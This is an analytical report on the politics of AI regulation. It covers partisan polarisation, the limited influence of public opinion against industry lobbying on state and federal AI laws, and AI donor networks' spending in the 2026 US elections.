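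Two trends can coincide without being connected, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science expressed more doubt about it. This shows that a cue from the other party can turn people against a view, but not that such cues caused most of the change over two decades.

In the best-known rival explanation, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway blame a disinformation campaign by conservative think tanks and industry. Merkley and Stecula reply that climate deniers appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles. But they concede that the campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, whose behaviour also affects voters. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, also found that political rhetoric drove conservatives' doubts about global warming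 but was not linked in this way to their views on evolution.

The dispute over genetically modified food did not divide the parties. In 2016 Pew Research Center found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought such food was worse for people's health. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's something Americans disagree about* (2016), only 14% thought scientists generally agreed that it was safe, although American scientists had reached that consensus. News stories that quoted an expert on genetically modified food also included a contrary expert about 40% of the time, compared with 17% for climate change. Public disagreement between experts evidently doesn't polarise voters unless they can tell which side their party is on.

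Voters can increasingly take cues on AI from party leaders, and the most prominent cue comes from a Republican president. If AI followed the same pattern as climate change, Trump's enthusiasm would draw Republicans toward AI and push Democrats away. The fall in Republican concern between 2023 and 2025 fits this pattern, as does OpenAI's reputation. But Democrats' concern rose fastest between 2021 and 2023, while Joe Biden was president, so something else was also worrying them.

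Data centres are a stronger counterexample. Trump championed them, yet Republican opposition to building them nearby rose 15 points between Annenberg's two surveys. People who can see their own electricity bill or a building site down the road need their party's guidance less than people judging the global climate. Safety tests for AI models are much further from daily life, so voters might follow their party more readily on those.

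Anthropic's reputation also fits poorly with the theory that voters simply follow partisan signals. In 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. If voters simply followed such signals, Democrats should have rated Anthropic far higher than Republicans did, but the two groups' ratings differed by one point in the Axios Harris poll. Republicans rated Anthropic's competitors higher than Democrats did, though, and may have rated Anthropic higher too before Trump's order. The poll hadn't included Anthropic before, so there is no earlier rating to compare.

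### Experiments on AI and party

No published experiment appears to have directly tested how party cues affect support for AI policies. A researcher could tell one group that Trump supports mandatory safety tests, tell a second group that leading Democrats do, and tell a third group neither, then compare the groups' support for the tests within each party.

The nearest experiment to a test of party cues on AI policy, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), examined whether partisans would discount bad news about their own side. It told participants about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, and also asked about AI policy. In one group of 1,477 people, who on average liked the Republican Party far more than the Democratic Party, 41% wanted to stop developing and using powerful AI for the time being. Few Republican politicians support anything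 like that, so those voters had not learned their position from the party's leaders. A later experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, ran from August to November 2026, but it prompted people to think about their identity instead of giving them party cues.

Surveys also find a partisan divide over AI outside the United States, although they can't establish its cause. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens, like American Democrats, were more in favor of moderating what AI systems produce than other parties' supporters were. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while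 optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt, and these beliefs aligned with existing political preferences. Parties in both countries could build on that division, but voters may have divided because of their general views on business and government, without any cue about AI.

### Splits inside the parties

Some of the most effective opposition to the Trump White House on AI has come from other Republicans. In 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Eichen and colleagues count 17 Republican governors who opposed it. Governors have an institutional reason to object, because such a ban takes power from their states. When the White House and its allies tried again that December, Republicans left the ban out of the annual defence bill. Most members of Congress favoured a more cautious approach, according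 to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025).

Social conservatives supply much of the argument against the industry. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, criticises the Republican leadership for trying to force preemption through in must-pass bills. The institute, a conservative think tank, also surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. The title of its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* is the result it wanted Republicans to notice. Because the institute campaigns on the issue, its wording needs the same scrutiny as any sponsored poll's.

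Republicans in Congress also disagree on details. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) found them split over whether platforms should be liable for harm to children and how to protect artists whose work AI companies use for training. On data centres, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri sponsored a bill to protect households from higher electricity prices, but *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) described his colleagues as "far from settling on a strategy". Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told E&E News that a new state law had already dealt with the problem.

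Democrats disagree about how far to restrict AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia opposed. According to *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (Cervantes, 2026), Sanders has also proposed giving the public half of the largest American AI companies through a state investment fund. Few of his colleagues want to sound that hostile to the industry. Mathur's interviewees mentioned the industry's campaign money and fear of falling behind China as reasons for caution, though many Democrats also sincerely want rules that protect consumers without stopping the technology.

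E&E News' *Data center boom creates political conundrum for the GOP* reports that Senator Adam Schiff of California expected Democrats to include data centres in their message about the cost of living. Progressives and moderates can campaign together on that message, since a candidate can criticise electricity bills without taking a position on superintelligence. For the same reason, a Democratic victory on the issue of data centres would not give the party an agreed policy on AI models.

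### What polarisation would do to AI laws

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any law until January 2029, so the Democrats' new majorities can't pass safety rules alone. If Republican voters came to see audits as a Democratic cause, Republican senators in safe seats would risk little by voting against them. Merkley and Stecula describe the same situation in climate policy.

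Party conflict already seems to have made cooperation harder. In 2024, twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats on a House task force agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that much of this bipartisanship had since "ground to a halt", and blamed Trump's hands-off approach. But he is criticizing the opposing party, and the earlier cooperation hadn't produced a comprehensive law either. Narrow bills can still pass easily. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing people's intimate images without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

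Division within a party can also block a law. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Some Congressional Lawmakers Have Attempted To Push Back Against AI Data Centers*, bills to restrict data centres stalled largely because Republicans disagreed with each other, while Google and Meta lobbied against some of them. A united party with full control of government doesn't face that obstacle. In Colorado, Democrats passed the insurance law over Republican opposition because they didn't need Republican votes.

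Competition between the parties also gives politicians a reason to care about AI. While neither party owned the issue, voters who wanted stricter rules had no obvious way to reward politicians for supporting them. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Annenberg's spring release that either party could gain if it convinced the public that it had the right approach. After Democrats began attacking Republicans over data centres, congressional Republicans proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act to spare households and small businesses the cost of upgrading the grid for those centres. The bill failed and its sponsor lost his seat, but Republicans might not have proposed it if they had felt safe on the issue.

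Deadlock in Congress protects AI companies from new federal duties, but it also prevents them from getting the national law they want to replace state rules. E&E News' *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers* reports that House Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats on such a law because they couldn't pass one without them. The more bitter the conflict in Washington becomes, the more AI companies will have to deal with state legislatures, where one party often has the votes to act alone.

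## When has public opinion moved a decision on AI?

Public opinion has done more to stop or shrink unpopular AI proposals than to produce the laws people say they want. Politicians have responded to it fastest on subjects that voters can easily picture, such as data centres and chatbots used by children. AI companies have usually had more say than voters in how they build and test their most capable models.

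### Theories of who gets their way

In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared voters to a thermostat, which turns on the heat only while a room is colder than its setting. He wrote the demand for more policy as R = P* − P, where P* is the amount people want and P is the amount they have. Suppose AI rules range from 0 (none) to 100 (a total ban), the average voter wants 60, and the law stands at 20. R is 40, so most people tell pollsters they want more regulation. If Congress passes a law that raises the level to 55, R drops to 5 and most of the demand disappears, although nobody's preferred level has changed.

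On this account, politicians respond to strong public demand, which then fades only if people notice what the government has done. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien compared the United States, Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) and found that governments responded more on salient issues, and that the public adjusted its demands less where several levels of government shared responsibility. Federal and state governments share responsibility for AI policy in the United States, so New Yorkers who haven't heard of their state's AI law may keep asking for one.

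Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business tends to get its way when the public is paying little attention. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on hostile takeovers, which matter a great deal to company managers but very little to voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because they could lobby, legislators deferred to their expertise, and reporters relied on them to explain the subject. Their advantage shrank when the public began paying attention to an issue, because politicians then had to worry about voters too.

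Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic about the public's influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They checked whether the federal government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of pollsters asking Americans about them between 1981 and 2002. They then estimated each group's influence while accounting for the others. Going from the lowest to the highest support among people on middle incomes changed the chance of adoption by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 76 points for affluent people (those near the top tenth of incomes) and 56 points for organised interest groups. Even proposals that 80% of the public favoured became policy only about 43% of the time.

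Critics dispute the finding about the middle class. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that Gilens and Page's method could badly underestimate middle-income influence. The affluent and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes counted. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. In reply to a similar criticism, Gilens argued that people who win only when the rich agree with them have no influence of their own.

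Applying Gilens and Page's test to AI would require knowing what affluent people want done about it, and few AI polls report their views separately. It is easier to compare decisions that attracted different amounts of attention, as Culpepper did. Even then, a law can match a poll without the public having influenced it.

Public opinion caused a decision if officials would have decided differently had the public wanted something else. It constrained a decision if it ruled out some options but left officials to choose among the rest. It was only an argument if officials had already made up their minds and cited the public to defend the result. Private records are the best way to tell these cases apart. It also helps to look at timing and to compare officials who faced similar voters but different lobbying.

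### From veto to law in California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk and several leading AI scientists supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

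Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both cited polls as evidence that the public agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, found between 59% and 70% of Californians in favour in three polls that summer. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against, after telling people that the bill could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines and drive companies out of the state. The gap suggests that most Californians had no firm view of the bill. Newsom could not run for governor again, and few people were likely to judge him on SB 1047 in any later election. His veto message appealed to the public's interests, warning that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, but there is no sign that public opinion decided the veto.

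A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the same subject. Public opinion can't easily explain why he accepted this one, since concern about AI in Pew Research Center's polls was no higher in 2025 than in 2023. The bill's content had changed much more. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, makes large developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits.

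New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After companies objected, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. She signed the law in December 2025, the same month Trump threatened states that regulated AI. In both states, voters who wanted rules got some, but companies influenced how strict they were. Public opinion seems to have made it awkward for a Democratic governor to end up with no law at all.

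Rules on particular uses of AI have passed more easily. Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy in August 2025. In May 2026 Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI law covering employment, consumer systems and services for young people, with votes from both parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Voters can understand these subjects without knowing how AI models are trained. But public attention doesn't guarantee the strictest rule. In October 2025, following widely reported cases of teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill requiring safeguards on companion chatbots but vetoed a tougher one that would have kept children from using many of them.

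### The 99–1 vote and the attempts that followed

Probably few people were following the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. It was a small part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote that May. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill.

Large technology companies wanted the ban. State attorneys general, legislators and governors from both parties opposed it, as did child-safety groups and musicians. Most Americans probably leaned against it too. In Eichen and colleagues' poll that April, 58% supported strict regulation of AI, although the question was not about who should regulate it. Eichen and colleagues point out that the Senate's vote matched public opinion but leave open what motivated the senators.

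The senators were less united than the 99–1 vote suggests. They had already turned the ban into a condition on $500 million of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations, then agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, on a five-year version, but she soon withdrew her support. Once the deal collapsed, Cruz had nothing to gain from defending the ban, and he too voted to remove it.

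Business lost here on an issue that drew little public attention, which fits poorly with the simplest version of Culpepper's account. But it lost to other organised groups, several of them made up of elected officials protecting their own powers. Public opinion was probably a background constraint, because senators risked little by voting to remove the ban and would have had to explain defending it.

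Hostile opinion did not stop Republican leaders from trying again. By November 2025 they were looking for a new bill to attach preemption to, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The next month Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, published a poll of 2,257 likely voters. In the poll, 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to block the Republican effort, as Common Dreams reported in *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, still avoided taking a position that week.

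Congress also left preemption out of the annual defence bill. Trump then signed his executive order, which required no vote in Congress. California had the most to lose from it, having enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify burdensome state laws, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in spring 2026 that this work had stalled.

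In the third attempt in Congress, House leaders and the White House tried to attach preemption to popular bills on children's online safety (PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*). In all three attempts, the sponsors placed an unpopular measure inside a bill that members would find hard to reject. That makes sense if they thought the measure would lose an open vote. It also fits Culpepper's account, since few voters read through a defence bill to find a clause about AI.

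The proposals became milder over time. Trump's order made an exception for state laws that protect children, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws for only three years. Under the draft, states could still regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would face outside audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day.

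Still, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected in a letter, warning that companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, exempted state laws protecting minors.

Sponsors exempted the state powers that voters care about most, which suggests that public opinion limited what they could propose. But they also needed Democratic votes and less opposition from state officials, and either need could have led to the same exemptions. Drafts and correspondence showing when each exemption appeared and who asked for it would help distinguish these explanations.

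The White House has had more success working quietly against a single state bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed to pass the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring it back, according to Keith.

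### Texas and the White House accord

The strongest case for public opinion having caused a decision is in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause in data-centre approvals in August 2026. Developers had no reason to want the pause. The approaching election, in which data centres had become a prominent issue, explains its timing better than any new fact about electricity or water. But permits never fully stopped, so opinion affected Abbott's announcement more than the state's actions.

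By September, Congress was also under more pressure to act. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but that any law would take time. On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) found in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had nearly lost its chance to act before the elections. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

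The White House responded with a voluntary accord instead. At the launch on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Polls that autumn found about two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation. The accord gave them visible action on AI safety, but without the legal duties most of them had in mind.

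Public opinion may have made it harder to do nothing, but the administration and the companies decided what to do. The summer's hacking incidents could have prompted the accord even if voters had been calm, since governments and companies also fear cyberattacks. The companies' December commitments leave them some discretion. According to CNA, they promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by then.

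### How companies influence rules out of public view

Corporate capture is the process by which public bodies come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, catalogued how AI companies pursue it. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin led the study, with colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere, and presented it at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They identified 27 methods in five categories:

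- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and donations
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in AI companies or go to work for them
- market influence, such as organising small firms to oppose a rule
- evasion of law, including breaking existing rules or interpreting them to suit the company
- influence on knowledge and debate, such as funding research or playing down risks

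The researchers then looked for these methods in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from articles they had shared with each other. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, including the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people coded each article and settled their differences by discussion.

The articles contained 249 instances, and all but 11 articles had at least one. Influence on debate and evasion of law were the most common categories. Almost half the articles also contained a justification for leaving companies alone, most often that regulation stifles innovation. The Reuters articles from early 2025 averaged about three methods each, up from about two in the earlier periods.

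These figures don't show how much influence companies have, because the coders looked for attempts at influence, which can fail. Some of the instances, such as breaches of copyright law, aren't attempts to change a rule. The coding also depended heavily on judgement, so another team could arrive at quite different totals. Before discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35.

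Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Companies were certainly lobbying over the AI Act throughout those negotiations, but journalists seldom mention it in ordinary news reports. A study based on news articles will therefore miss the quietest methods of influence, which Culpepper would expect to work best.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture, but they urge people to treat it as an emergency. One of the researchers concedes in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they cannot show capture causes citizens to lose influence.

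*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined about 30 American regulations and nearly 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the ways businesses had asked for, but not in the ways other groups had. None of the rules concerned AI, for which the evidence comes mainly from interviews. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 policy experts how companies influence AI rules, and 15 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems officials consider in the first place and so may never need to fight a bill.

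### The case for listening to industry

Companies argue that officials can't write workable AI rules without their help. Many bills, including SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act, apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Someone has to judge whether the dangerous models are the ones above that threshold, and a poll can't help. The people who know most about how models' abilities grow with training usually work for the companies that train them. Newsom's objection that smaller models might be just as dangerous was at least a serious one.

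Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave Keith's panel an example of lawmakers overlooking such details. Some states require websites to check users' ages but limit the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He argued that conflicting rules burden small firms most and that some of these firms might withdraw from strict states. The same objection applies even when a law does exactly what voters asked for.

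But knowing how to carry out a rule doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much risk the public should accept. Expert claims can also depend on convenient assumptions. Schruers's association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association's own economist expects from faster AI adoption.

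*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulators are especially easy to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It warns lawmakers against rushing to regulate, since hurried rules may end up serving the industry. The usual remedy is to give the government its own expertise. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have spent $300 million over three years on the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. With their own testers, officials could still consult companies but could also check what the companies told them.

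### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union passed its AI Act through an elected parliament after wide consultation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls it the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026). An amending law postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (*MARLA*, 2026).

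Executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral had publicly requested a two-year pause in Europe's AI rules, and the American government was also pressing for lighter rules. European voters had not asked for either. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, 84% said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency.

There were also practical reasons for delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with were late, and by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named all the authorities needed to enforce the Act. Lobbying and unreadiness both favored delay, so it is impossible to tell from the delay alone which mattered more. Postponing technical duties attracted little public attention. The amendment left in place the separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

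In Britain, Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. Two years later, the government had not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay close to the Trump administration. In a national survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72% of people said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, but the issue was not important enough to most voters for ministers to fear breaking the promise.

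Public anger can affect AI rules even in China, where the government doesn't face competitive elections. In September 2020 a widely shared article in the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to break traffic laws and risk their lives to arrive on time. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require such companies to protect workers' rights when they use algorithms to assign orders and set pay and hours. The sequence suggests that public opinion had an influence, but censors had allowed the anger to spread, and they might not have if the article had blamed the Party.

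Chinese companies can influence rules too. China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have made companies guarantee that their training data was truthful. After comments from companies and scholars, the final version required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. Officials also had economic reasons to soften the rules, since they wanted China to compete with the United States. Without independent polls or news media, nobody outside the government can tell what the Chinese public thought of the change.

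Some of these judgements could change if better records became available.

| Decision | Likely role of public opinion | Evidence that would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Argument | Advice to Newsom that relied on voters' views |
| Removal of the ten-year ban | Constraint | Senators who changed sides after hearing from constituents |
| Trump's preemption order | Little, except perhaps on children | Early drafts that already exempted child-safety laws |
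| California and New York safety laws | Constraint | Governors with equally worried voters who felt free to block any law |
| Texas pause | Cause of the announcement | Private advice giving another reason, such as strain on the grid |
| White House accord | Constraint | Companies agreeing to the same terms before the summer's incidents |
| EU delay | Little | Ministers citing voters' complaints in negotiations |
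| No British bill | Little | Cabinet papers showing fear that voters would dislike a bill |
| Chinese protections for riders | Cause, within limits set by officials | A draft with the same protections from before the article |

### Since the November elections

The first major law affecting AI after the elections, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, gave something to both voters and industry. Trump signed it on 3 December 2026. It speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, and requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. The White House presented the law as a response to voters' worries about the cost of living (Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

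The same law gives opponents of a project less time to challenge it on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction. Some communities could therefore lose ways to stop a data centre, a month after voters across the country supported local limits on them. Voters got a measure on electricity bills, which are easy to explain in a campaign, while developers gained on the rules about who may sue, which are harder to explain. Culpepper would predict this division, although most of the law concerns other kinds of energy and infrastructure, and its sponsors had unveiled it before the elections.

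Congress passed the law before the members elected in November took their seats. The Senate approved it by 62 to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour and 11 Republicans against, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Some progressives wanted to use the Democrats' coming majority to demand better terms. Two Massachusetts Democrats responded differently to the bill. Representative Jim McGovern complained that the House was voting on a complicated bill without the usual hearings, while Representative Jake Auchincloss supported it partly because data-centre operators would have to pay for extra power capacity (Neenan, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*, 2026).

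Congress has done less about AI models. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would also require companies to disclose when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him. Van Hollen, the Maryland senator who proposed a joint committee on AI, lost his challenge for the Senate Democrats' leadership. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees.

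Chip exports have moved up the agenda more quickly. The leaders of both parties in the House said they supported adding restrictions to the year-end defence bill. Their statements followed newspaper investigations of sales to China and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, so attention to the issue rose well after most campaigns had settled on their messages. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to question officials about those sales and to ask companies how they test their models. Hearings could reveal some of the private lobbying that news reports miss.

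The White House has not changed its position on regulation. In November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of strict regulation" of AI, though he also said people should be careful with it.

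## What did money and votes achieve in the 2026 American elections?

Voters restricted data centres in dozens of towns in 2026, and several candidates who wanted stricter AI rules won seats in Congress. Democrats gained ground almost everywhere, so it is hard to show that AI decided any of those races. Two networks of AI donors together spent about $117 million, but nobody has shown how many seats that money changed, if any.

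### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, the super PAC network whose sister nonprofit paid influencers to praise American AI, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one national law in place of state rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) put its funds at $125 million, from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), one arm, Think Big, supports Democrats and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. The network is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund and used some of it to punish critics and deter other politicians.

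Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, to help candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News reports that one of its groups raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic also sells AI models, so candidates on both sides benefited from money from AI companies or investors.

Neither AI network was among the largest spenders. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit says Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections and Fairshake spent $166 million. According to Newsweek, Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, more than the two AI networks spent in total.

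The networks' advertisements didn't always mention AI. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes one for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that presented him as a loyal Trump conservative and mentioned investment in American technology but not AI. A win for a candidate like Gober wouldn't show that voters share his donors' views on AI.

### Why 85% may be no better than 59%

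Just after the election, Bloomberg reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates had won seats in Congress. Public First, by its own figures, had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi lost one of them by 48.71% to 49.19%, with nearly all votes counted (Tammye, 2026, *Scott Colom declared winner in Mississippi Senate race*). Bloomberg did not name the other, so Leading the Future had either 41 or 42 winners.

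That makes Leading the Future's win rate 85% or 88%, compared with 59% for Public First. But Leading the Future spread its money widely and supported many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. A fairer measure compares each network's wins with the number expected without its spending. We calculate that number by adding up each candidate's chance of winning without the network's help.

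The chances in this table are invented, but the numbers of candidates and wins are real.

| Network | Invented chances | Expected wins | Actual wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 40 candidates at 97%, 8 at 40% | 42 | 41 or 42 | −1 or 0 |
| Public First | 6 candidates at 95%, 11 at 30% | 9 | 10 | +1 |

On these assumptions, the network with the lower win rate gained a seat and the other gained nothing. Even if they hold, this is weak evidence, because luck alone would typically move each total by between one and two seats if every race were independent. Luck matters even more in practice, since a national swing helps or hurts many candidates at once.

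Finding the candidates' real chances would require forecasts made before the spending began, for both primaries and general elections. In April, Fox News reported that Leading the Future would spend $1.5 million on primaries in three reliably Republican districts. Money can matter a great deal even in a "safe" seat, because a candidate with a 50% chance in the primary and a 95% chance in November has only a 47.5% chance overall. One of the three candidates, Aaron Flint of Montana, reached the general election but lost it, which suggests that forecasts made in the spring would have overestimated Republicans' chances.

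### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) noted that he was then far behind the leading candidates. The network said it would oppose politicians across the country who followed his example.

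It spent about $8 million against Bores, but its opponents spent more to defend him. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported that several super PACs spent more than $18 million supporting him, including roughly $12 million from Public First's network. Bloomberg later put Public First's share at $15 million, which may include spending that the network had not yet reported in June.

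Bores lost on 23 June, finishing a close second among five candidates. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bores did not support one. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI was about to hire, said it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

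Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack and that the backlash brought him close to winning. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Bores also had months to campaign and at least $15 million of advertising on his side. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, dismissed such claims as spin to excuse a defeat. To settle the argument, we would need to know how Bores would have done if neither side had spent anything.

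The race had a clearer effect on the donors. Bloomberg reports that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. If so, even though Bores lost, the next legislator who writes an AI safety law has less to fear than he did.

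### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, was defending a seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline" and presenting her as more interested in promoting data centres than in lowering living costs. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andrews also campaigned for phone-free schools and more protection for children online. As Graham's position worsened in the last weeks, committees linked to Leading the Future stepped in to help her, but she lost.

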